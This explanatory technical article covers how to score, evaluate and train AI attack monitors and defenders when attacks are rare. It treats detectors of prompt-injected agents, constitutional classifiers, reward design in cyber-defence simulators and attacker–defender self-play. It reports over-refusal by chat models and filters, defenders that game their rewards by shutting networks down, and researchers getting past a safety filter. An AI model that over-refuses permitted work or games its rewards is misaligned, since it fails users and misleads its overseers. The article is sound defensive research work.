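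The detection rate counts only real attacks, so a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100 per cent. The rate is therefore useful only alongside the false-positive rate. It is safer to group cases by the monitor's forecast. For example, an employer can take all the cases that the monitor gave a 10 per cent chance of being an attack and check whether about a tenth of them were attacks.

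### Proper scoring rules

If a monitor reports probabilities, a *proper scoring rule* removes the reason to exaggerate. This is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the monitor reports the probability it actually believes. Let *r* be the reported probability of an attack. Two common penalties are

Brier: (1 − *r*)² for an attack, *r*² for a harmless case

logarithmic: −ln *r* for an attack, −ln(1 − *r*) for a harmless case

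If the monitor believes that the probability is *q*, its expected Brier penalty is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

The monitor's report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *q*. The table shows the expected penalties for a case with a 1 per cent chance of being an attack. The last column shows the Brier penalty if the employer scores only real attacks.

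| Reported chance | Brier | Logarithmic | Brier, attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.0180 | 0.127 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.9900 | infinite | 0 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules are both proper, so on average a monitor that estimates a 1 per cent chance of attack scores best by reporting 1 per cent. If only attacks were scored, it would do best by reporting 100 per cent. The Brier penalty barely distinguishes 1 per cent from zero, so ignoring rare attacks would worsen a monitor's score very little. The logarithmic penalty is much harsher when a monitor calls a real attack impossible, but a single mislabelled case can then dominate the score.

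Lerch and colleagues explain that weighting a proper scoring rule by the outcome makes it improper. If an employer multiplied the penalty by 100 whenever an attack occurred, because attacks matter more, the report with the best expected score for the monitor would rise from 1 to about 50 per cent. It is simpler to score the probabilities without weights and account for the harm of a miss when setting the threshold. Some weighted rules remain proper, but in simulations by Lerch and colleagues they were generally no better than the ordinary logarithmic rule at distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones.

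A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities only if the labels are correct. Suppose 2 per cent of cases are attacks, but half of them go unnoticed and are recorded as harmless. A monitor that reports a 1 per cent chance of attack will then score better than one that correctly reports 2 per cent, so training would teach a monitor to predict only discovered attacks. Blocking and selective investigation also remove labels, as described earlier. Finley had a milder version of this problem, because tornado reports were incomplete and some of the 72 apparent false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

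### What the area under the curve leaves out

Many detectors produce a suspicion score that is not a probability. Researchers usually summarise the performance of these detectors with a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The area under the curve, or *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

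Suppose a detector gives three attacks scores of 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless cases scores of 8, 3, 2 and 1. The attack has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of an attack and a harmless case, so the AUROC is 0.83. Flagging every case that scores 4 or more catches all three attacks and raises one false alarm, so precision is 75 per cent. If each harmless case were replaced with 1,000 identical ones, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the same threshold would raise 1,000 false alarms and precision would fall to 0.3 per cent.

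Precision falls as the base rate falls. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured one detector on three collections of data. Its precision was 100 per cent where all the cases were targets, 91 per cent where most were, and only 18.3 per cent where about a tenth were. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7 per cent for the last collection, so the base rate explains almost all of the drop.

A rare target can also change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images. A combination of several detectors had 9.4 times the false-positive rate of one of them used alone. If 1 per cent of images were AI-generated, the single detector's precision would be 57 per cent and the combination's 13 per cent.

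If detectors' thresholds are fixed, ranking them by precision gives the same order at every base rate, because the order depends only on their likelihood ratios. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI tools that check academic references, therefore treats the ranking of tools and their usefulness as separate questions. If 2 per cent of references were faulty, GPT-5.1 would raise about 24 false alarms for each faulty reference it caught. Even the best tool would raise four or five at base rates of 1 to 2 per cent.

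### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

An attacker can sometimes hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads. Several research groups have built detectors that look for signs of this in the record of the agent's actions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the cases in test sets that included both harmless and bad ones. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test the detector on data from a second source.

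Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors of their own, mainly on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial agent records covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. One simple statistical detector used the names of the tools the agent called and features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls. Its AUROC was high, at 0.879, but when they set its threshold to catch 80 per cent of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77 per cent of attacks in the test data and flagged 19 per cent of harmless sessions.

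If 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, this detector would flag 203 of every 1,000. About 15 of those flagged would be real attacks, a precision of 7.6 per cent. A small neural network that used the sequence of calls as input had an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 24 per cent at the same attack rate, but it caught only 68 per cent of attacks.

The choice of harmless cases mattered about as much as the base rate. AgentDrift contains *hard negatives*, harmless records that look like attacks. The statistical detector flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless records and 39 per cent of hard negatives, so its precision at a 2 per cent attack rate depended on the mixture:

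| Harmless records in the test | Precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 3.9% |

A developer could therefore triple the reported precision by leaving out the difficult cases, without improving the detector at all.

The detectors also performed worse on tools they had not seen in training. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding a growing share of the tool names in the test data. They compared the two detectors already described with a simpler one that used only behaviour, and with a version of the neural network trained with some tool names hidden.

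| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Neural network, trained with hidden names | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The ordinary neural network was better than the two statistical detectors when every tool was familiar, and worse than both when none was. The rankings began to change when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. The network's training data had included no unknown tools, and it tended to treat one as a sign of attack. Hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this. A company that keeps adding tools would therefore learn little from a test that used only familiar ones.

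Next, Abbasi and colleagues applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift to AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real AI models. None did better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The attacks in AgentDojo could be detected, since the same kinds of detector had AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. The one with 0.996 used words in the text to distinguish attacked runs from harmless ones. It had done just as well within AgentDrift, where the token "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of ordinary harmless training records and only 5 per cent of attacked ones. It had apparently learned how each benchmark was made instead of how a hijacked agent behaves. Several detectors also relied on a cue that an attacker could control, and some of them missed nearly every attack when the researchers changed that cue.

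AlignmentCheck, a ready-made monitor, performed better when the benchmark changed. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal that the user did not set, and it had not been trained on either benchmark. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93 with either of two language models. But if 2 per cent of cases were attacks, its yes-or-no verdicts would have a precision of only 9.6 per cent with Llama 3.3. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision would be 32 per cent on AgentDojo and 5.4 per cent on AgentDrift. The AgentDojo results may overstate its performance, since Meta had used that benchmark to evaluate AlignmentCheck.

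Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations:

1. Report precision as well as AUROC, at stated attack rates such as 1 to 10 per cent and with margins of error. Precision should be given both at a fixed threshold and as an average over thresholds.
2. Describe the harmless cases in the test, and give separate false-positive rates for each kind and detection rates for each pattern of attack.
3. State what share of tool calls involved tools seen in training, and include a test with many new ones.
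4. Choose thresholds without using the test data and report how well they carry over. If new tools are likely, hide some tool names during training.
5. Try a simple text-based detector to see whether the wording gives away the answers, and vary any cues that an attacker controls.
6. When a detector moves to a second benchmark, also train one there for comparison, and explain how the test labels failed attacks.
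7. Put ready-made monitors through the same tests, including their default verdicts at a stated attack rate.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. AgentDrift is artificial, and the AgentDojo test had only 392 harmless records. The researchers did not run the detectors from the eleven evaluations they reviewed, and some of those detectors may do better. The true share of hijacked sessions may also be well below 2 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent the main detector's precision would be 0.4 per cent.

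### The same problems in 1998 and 1999

Intrusion detection researchers had faced most of these difficulties a quarter of a century earlier. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded large tests of intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999. For these tests, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated an Air Force base's network, used software to imitate hundreds of users, and mixed attacks into the traffic.

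*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports tests of 18 systems from eight research groups against more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Each system's score was the share of attacks it detected while raising no more than 10 false alarms a day. The best systems in each category caught an average of 72 per cent of familiar attacks but only 19 per cent of new ones. All the systems completely missed the same ten attack types.

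*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) criticised the tests, mainly the 1998 round. It found no published evidence that the artificial traffic set off false alarms as often as real traffic would. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic, much of it from badly written software, and some of it looks just like an attack. The designers did not seem to have considered these hard negatives.

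The simulated network also carried very little traffic. McHugh estimated a few tens of kilobits a second, compared with about 10 megabits at a university engineering school with 1,000 computers. On a busier network, the same detectors might raise 10 to 100 times as many false alarms a day. The number of false alarms per day therefore depends on the traffic as much as on the detector. Lippmann and colleagues gave a similar warning and planned to check the rates on real traffic.

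DARPA's target was a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, but McHugh objected that DARPA had not said what this was a percentage of. If a system makes a million decisions a day and its operator can handle 100 alarms a day, five of them real, the false-positive rate can be no higher than 0.0095 per cent, about a tenth of the target. The 1998 data also had an unrealistic mixture of attacks, with similar numbers of several kinds, although simple probing was by far the most common in practice.

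McHugh thought the most useful part of the 1999 round was asking developers to explain their systems' mistakes. Some systems had no rule for a new attack, some did not examine the relevant kind of traffic, and some had thresholds too high to detect slow probing. Each cause needs a different fix, and a single score could not have distinguished them.

Sommer and Paxson argued in 2010 that intrusion detection does not fit the "closed world" assumed by most machine learning, in which the training data represent everything the system will meet. Abbasi and colleagues cite this work, and the unfamiliar tools in their study are a recent example of the problem.

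### A worked score report

Suppose a company's AI agents run 100,000 sessions a day, each alarm costs $50 to check, and staff have time for 100 false alarms a day. The company is choosing between two monitors. It uses the company's past traffic to set each monitor's threshold so that about 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions set off an alarm, then confirms the rate on newer traffic. It also tests both monitors on 400 planted attacks that the monitors' developers have never seen, half of familiar kinds and half of new kinds.

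| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| False alarms a day | 100 | 100 |
| Detection rate, all planted attacks | 60% (margin of error 55–65%) | 35% (30–40%) |
| Detection rate, familiar attacks | 90% | 50% |
| Detection rate, new attacks | 30% | 20% |

B has the higher AUROC, but A catches far more attacks within the budget. AUROC counts performance at every threshold, including those that would flag a fifth of harmless sessions and raise 20,000 false alarms a day.

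The company doesn't know how common real attacks are. In such cases, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. The cost of catching each real attack is the cost of checking an alarm divided by the precision.

| Base rate | Precision, A | Cost per catch, A | Precision, B | Cost per catch, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 86% | $58 | 78% | $64 |
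| 1 in 1,000 | 38% | $133 | 26% | $193 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.7% | $880 | 3.4% | $1,480 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | $8,400 | 0.35% | $14,300 |

If catching an attack saves $10,000, A is worth its checking costs at all four base rates, but B is not worth its costs at the lowest one. This assumes that half of real attacks are of familiar kinds. If all of them were of new kinds, each catch by A would cost about $16,700 at the lowest base rate.

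The budget also depends on the mix of harmless traffic. Suppose hard negatives make up 2.5 per cent of sessions, and A flags 2 per cent of them and 0.05 per cent of ordinary sessions. If a new project doubled the number of hard negatives, A would raise about 148 false alarms a day instead of 99, and the staff would fall behind.

The company could reduce the cost by checking only the sessions where an attack could do the most harm, which *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also suggests. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack, and the tenth of sessions with access to customer data contains eight of the day's ten attacks. If the company checked only those sessions, A would catch about five attacks a day instead of six, but raise only 10 false alarms. The cost per catch would fall from about $880 to $154, and the staff could use some of the time saved to lower the threshold for those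 sessions.

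## How can an AI defender be trained when real attacks are scarce?

A monitor trained only on real traffic would see very few attacks. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries actions, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Each attempt, such as judging one session, is an *episode*, and the model changes a little after each batch of episodes. If one episode in 10,000 contains an attack, about 90 per cent of batches of 1,000 episodes contain none. A monitor that never raises an alarm gets the best possible score on those batches.

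Even when attacks do occur, a monitor trained by reward may learn nothing from them, because it is rewarded only for those it flags. If one case in 10,000 were an attack, a monitor that flagged 1 per cent of cases at random would catch its first attack after about a million cases and 10,000 false alarms. If a catch earned 1,000 points and a false alarm lost 1, each random flag would lose about 0.9 points on average. Training would therefore teach the monitor to stop flagging before it had learned to recognise an attack. With labelled examples, the monitor can learn without first flagging an attack by chance, but the developer still has to find enough attacks to label.

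### Oversampling attacks

A developer with a simulator can put an attack in half of the episodes. To keep the averages correct, the developer multiplies each result by an *importance weight*:

weight = true probability / probability in training

*FIRE* (2022) uses this method to prepare a computing network for rare failures. If attacks make up one in 10,000 real episodes but half of the training episodes, each attack gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and each harmless episode gets a weight of almost 2.

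This can make estimates much more precise. Suppose a monitor misses a fifth of attacks and each miss costs $10,000, so misses cost an average of $0.20 per episode. An estimate of that average from 10,000 ordinary episodes would have a standard error of about $0.45, more than twice the average. With the same number of episodes, half of them containing attacks, the standard error would be $0.006.

But weights can also add noise, especially when an episode has many steps. Suppose a real attacker acts in 10 per cent of steps and the developer raises this to 50 per cent in training. A step with an attack then has a weight of 0.2 and a quiet step 1.8. An episode's weight is the product of its steps' weights, so an episode of twenty quiet steps has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. Such episodes make up 12 per cent of real use but only about one in a million training episodes. Most training runs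 would contain none, and a single one would outweigh nearly everything else in its run.

*When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work showing that weighting the states a system passes through, instead of whole sequences of steps, can help a great deal. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022), Corso, Kim and colleagues developed algorithms that learn what to simulate in each state to make failures more common. They combine several sampling schemes, partly because a system can fail in more than one way. A simpler option is to change only the chance that an episode contains an attacker, so that each episode has a single weight.

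### Rewards, thresholds and the true base rate

Suppose a monitor earns *a* for a catch, loses *b* for a false alarm and gets nothing for staying silent. If *q* is the probability of an attack, an alarm earns *qa* − (1 − *q*)*b* on average. This is positive when

*q* > *b*/(*a* + *b*)

The rewards therefore set the threshold, just as the harms from misses and false alarms did earlier. With *a* = 99 and *b* = 1, a monitor that learns perfectly will flag any case with more than a 1 per cent chance of being an attack.

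The difficulty is that the monitor learns this probability from its training data, so its odds need the correction for a changed base rate given earlier. The correction works because the evidence in a case multiplies the base-rate odds by the same factor in training and in use. If half of the training cases are attacks and *p* is the base rate in use, it becomes

odds in use = odds in training × *p*/(1 − *p*)

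The table applies this to a monitor trained on half attacks and used where one case in 10,000 is an attack.

| Monitor's estimate | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in a million |
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 0.98% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% |

Without the correction, a monitor with a 1 per cent threshold would flag any case it rated higher, although only the last row justifies an alarm. The developer can make the correction by raising the threshold to about 99 per cent, multiplying the false-alarm penalty by 9,999 during training, or using importance weights, which have the same effect as the larger penalty. The threshold is the easiest to change later if attacks become more common. If the monitor answers only "flag" or "pass", the developer has to build the correction into its training.

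The correction requires the monitor's scores to be very precise. The difference between 99 and 99.9 per cent hardly matters when half of all cases are attacks, but when attacks are rare it determines whether an alarm is useful or wasted. The monitor needs many harmless examples to learn that difference. The formula also assumes that the attacks in training look like real ones, which is doubtful if a developer invented them.

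### Training defenders in simulated networks

Some AI defenders act on a network directly, for example by restoring a computer that an intruder has taken over. Developers can train them in a simulator where attacks are common, but must still decide what to reward. A *sparse* reward arrives only in a few situations, and a *dense* one arrives at almost every step.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, compared two sparse rewards and one dense reward in the simulator Yawning Titan. An attacker spread along a line of 2 to 50 computers. It acted in 90 per cent of steps, and its attacks always succeeded. The defender could scan the network or restore a computer, and in some versions could also place decoys. One sparse reward gave a point for each step that ended with no computer compromised. The other took away a point when every computer was compromised. The dense reward took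 away a point for each compromised computer.

The researchers trained 25 defenders for each reward and setting. They then counted compromised computers after every action, because an attacker could take over a computer and lose it within one step. The table shows the average number of compromised computers in the largest network.

| Setting | Point for a clean network | Penalty for total loss | Penalty per computer |
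|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker moves first, no decoys | 0.9 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Defender moves first, no decoys | 12.7 | 26.5 | 8.3 |
| Defender moves first, decoys | 1.4 | 24.3 | 8.4 |

Rewarding the defender for a clean network produced the best possible result in the first setting. In the second, a step could end with a clean network only if the attacker did nothing. That happened a tenth of the time, so the defender received the reward too rarely to learn from it. Decoys made the reward useful again by letting the defender block attacks in advance.

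Defenders trained with the penalty for total loss did worst in all three settings. As a defender improves, total losses become rarer, so it has fewer examples to learn from. The dense reward measured nearly the same thing as the final score, so defenders trained on it probably did worse because they learned less efficiently rather than because they were pursuing a different goal. Better-tuned training might narrow the difference.

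A follow-up paper, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), included a more realistic simulator, MiniCAGE, with 13 computers in three subnetworks. Defenders rewarded for a clean network allowed an average of 1.29 compromised computers, compared with 1.41 for those trained on the simulator's usual reward, which combines many penalties. They also used the disruptive restore action less, although nothing in their reward discouraged it.

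The advantage is less clear on other measures. In the worst 5 per cent of tests, attackers compromised an average of 3.1 computers with the sparse reward and 2.0 with the usual one. With the sparse reward, they also disrupted the main operational server more often (0.28 times per episode, up from 0.03), but gained privileged access in the two more sensitive subnetworks less often (1.6 times, down from 30). Bates and colleagues consider the sparse policy better aligned with security, but a company that mainly needed to keep that server running might disagree.

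The reward for a clean network would also be hard to use outside a simulator, because undetected intruders make it uncertain whether the network is clean. In Yawning Titan, the attacker was nearly always active, so a clean network was good evidence of the defender's skill. If attacks came in one episode in 10,000, a defender that did nothing would collect almost the whole reward.

### Defenders that shut everything down

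If a reward counts only compromised computers, a defender can get a perfect score by disconnecting the whole network. Bates and colleagues did not let their Yawning Titan defenders isolate computers in the 2025 experiments, so this problem could not arise. A developer who allows isolation has to penalise the defender for lost service. If keeping a computer connected for an hour is worth *u*, and an intruder controlling it for that hour does harm *h*, disconnecting it is worthwhile when the probability of an intrusion is above *u*/*h*. With *u* at $5 and *h* at $1,000, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. If the reward leaves out *u*, the threshold is zero, and the defender is rewarded for disconnecting a computer on the slightest suspicion.

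Paying the defender for each computer it restores causes a different problem. The defender could let the attacker back in, restore the same computer and collect the bonus again. *Potential-based shaping* gives feedback on each step without rewarding this cycle. The developer chooses a function Φ that rates how good each state of the network is, and adds to the ordinary reward

*F* = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

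Here γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that sets how much less later rewards count. If Φ is minus the number of compromised computers and γ is 1, losing a computer subtracts a point and restoring it adds a point, so the cycle earns nothing.

Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel except at the two ends:

total = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the developer sets Φ to zero at the end of the episode, the total shaping reward depends only on the first state, which the defender does not control, so the best policy stays the same. Bates and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng and others that shaping must take this form to guarantee that the best policy is unchanged. They regard it as an open question whether anyone can find a suitable Φ when the defender sees only part of the network.

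*Difference rewards* give an agent credit for the change it makes:

difference reward = outcome with the agent's action − outcome with a default action

In a simulator, the developer can replay the same attack with the defender idle and measure *L*₀, the harm that would have occurred without the defender. Nobody can observe *L*₀ in real use.

| Episode | Harm with an idle defender | Harm with the defender | Difference reward |
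|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, defender does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No attack, defender disconnects computers | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Severe attack, good defence | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Mild attack, useless defence | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A reward based only on the harm that occurred would rank the good defence in the third row below the useless one in the fourth. The difference reward corrects for the severity of the attack. This removes a lot of noise, and it does not change which policy is best, because the defender cannot influence *L*₀.

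The replay is only as realistic as the simulated attacker. If that attacker never gives up against a strong defence, the defender gets no credit for deterrence. Difference rewards can also undervalue backups. If two monitors would each have stopped an attack alone, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Training might then let one of them become lax.

### Synthetic attacks and harmless look-alikes

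Developers of chatbot filters can write their own attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", which lists permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The team then translated, rephrased and disguised them, had a model invent further attacks, and added ordinary harmless requests.

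Anthropic made the first version of the filter as robust as possible, and it refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai. For the next version, which covered chemical weapons, the team added many more harmless categories, varied the data more and reset the thresholds. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though refusals rose more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions. With the filter, the chatbot blocked 95 per cent of test attacks, including kinds absent from the training data, compared with 14 per cent without it.

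The team chose thresholds that caught the most test attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. For example, the false positive rate could rise by no more than half a percentage point on a public collection of longer chats. This method does not require knowing the base rate, which is a considerable advantage when real attacks are so rare.

A filter that reads an answer while the chatbot is still writing it has a further difficulty. The training label describes the whole conversation, but the filter has to judge the beginning before any harm appears. If a harmful and a harmless conversation start with the same sentences, ordinary training pushes the filter towards a 50 per cent suspicion of that harmless beginning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduce this problem by weighting the error at each token (a word or part of one) by

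*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z*/τ)

Here *z*ₜ is the filter's score at token *t*, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The sum covers all the tokens. Tokens that the filter rates as harmless get little weight, so passing a harmless beginning adds almost no penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which makes sense because a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

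Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, the last of which is the newer filter described at the start:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
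| Check on internal activity, then a filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system needed 3.5 per cent as much extra computing as the first. It had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. If it had been no more robust than the first system, it would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of showing one vulnerability or none. The evidence that it needs less computing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

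Harmless look-alikes now make up much of the training data for some filters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter that anyone can download, was trained on about 1.26 million records. Of these, 35 per cent are harmful requests, 48 per cent are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 17 per cent are ordinary harmless requests. This mixture should help a filter learn to tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones. But real traffic contains a much smaller share of attacks, so a developer still has to correct the filter's scores for that difference or set its threshold using ordinary traffic.

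### Over-refusal

Even without a separate filter, a chatbot's own training can also make it refuse so often that it is useless as a defender. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked chat models to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. For either Sonnet or Opus, an error rate based only on the sequences it examined would leave out nearly half of the test.

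Developers sometimes accept over-refusal for a while. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set its filters to catch some harmless requests, and they blocked nearly everything about biology. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions.

A false alarm does less harm if the request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused, which justifies a lower threshold. If the weaker model's answer is 80 per cent as useful, a false alarm loses a fifth as much usefulness as an outright refusal would, and the best threshold is about a fifth as high. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of how much is lost. On one test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of those it handled itself and 22.0 per cent overall, including those that went to Opus. But on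 a test of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93 to 56 per cent when the safeguards intervened. The average rate of false alarms can therefore be low even when one group of users is heavily affected.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found a way past the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic retrained the filter to block that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but this also made it flag more harmless coding requests.

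Anthropic changed its biology filter in the other direction, to reduce false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the filter on new data. In its tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests then went to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. But it published no miss rates, so it is hard to say how much the filter's judgement improved and how much the company simply relaxed it. Anthropic said the safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they still intervened more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

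Quick fixes for over-refusal tend to make a model more willing to answer everything. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) identified the words that led four Llama models to refuse harmless requests. It then tested rephrasing the requests, telling the model to ignore those words, and steering the model's attention away from them. All three methods made the models answer more harmless requests, but also more harmful ones. The newest model had the best balance between answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

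*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models whose safety training used answers containing a statement of refusal, the reasons for refusing without that statement, or both. Its human judges also counted an answer as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the main information. This rule is sensible because a model could otherwise improve its score by giving vague advice.

### Training an attacker alongside the defender

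A fixed set of synthetic attacks becomes less useful as the defender learns to stop them. Developers can instead train an attacker model at the same time, so that the attacks become harder as the defender improves.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both roles. As the attacker, it rewrote requests, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious. As the defender, it answered the rewritten requests, and a separate model judged the exchange. The defender got one score for avoiding harmful answers and another for refusing only when it should. The table sets both scores at 1 point.

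| Request | Response | Avoiding harm | Refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Answers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If every request were harmful, a defender could get the maximum score by refusing everything. When half are harmless, refusing everything scores an average of 1, while a defender that can tell the requests apart scores 2. The attacker's score is the reverse of the defender's, so the attacker gains by finding harmless requests that the defender refuses.

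With these scores, refusing is better when a request has more than a one in three chance of being harmful. If half of the training requests are harmful but only one in 10,000 is harmful in use, a request with a one in three chance of being harmful in training has about a one in 20,000 chance in use. The game therefore needs the same base-rate correction as any other training on frequent attacks.

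Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender would be safe against every prompt if training reached equilibrium. The proof uses a simpler game in which a refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less. At equilibrium the defender must average at least 0, because it could always refuse. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The guarantee depends on how well the judge identifies harm, and real training may never reach equilibrium.

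In experiments, training the attacker and defender together cut the success rate of attacks on already safety-trained models by up to 95 per cent. The jointly trained attacker produced attacks that were about 18 per cent more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The latter had settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. Training on the game alone could make the model worse at ordinary conversation, so the researchers sometimes mixed in examples of normal answers.

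Joint training can fail if either side becomes too strong. An attacker that never succeeds gets no useful feedback, which brings back the problem of rare rewards. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker for a while first so that the defender does not dominate.

OpenAI has used this approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to hijack AI agents through the material the agents read. This took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. The attacker earned a reward for a successful attack within set limits, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they could not succeed by refusing to work. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many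 defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses.

OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test with scenarios absent from training, the attacker succeeded against that model in less than 4 per cent of attempts. For a harder set of tests, OpenAI withheld the attacker's strongest attacks and some entire task types from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of those attacks, depending on the test. This is progress on unfamiliar cases, though many of the strongest attacks still succeeded.

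Most of these tests used the same attacker that supplied the training data. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a 2025 collection written by people, which suggests that its training carried over to other attackers. But those people wrote their attacks against older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that the attacker used in training did not generate.

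Suppose the attacker model finds the kinds of attack that make up 80 per cent of real ones, and training cuts the defender's miss rate on those from 30 to 2 per cent. If the miss rate on the other kinds stays at 30 per cent, the defender will miss 7.6 per cent of real attacks, but tests with the same attacker will show only 2 per cent. Once real attackers discover which kinds still work, the miss rate could return to 30 per cent. The risk is probably greatest when the attacker and defender come from the same model, since the defender may also fail to recognise attacks that the attacker never produces. Developers can reduce this risk by adding attacks from people and unrelated models, and by keeping some kinds of attack out of training for use in tests.
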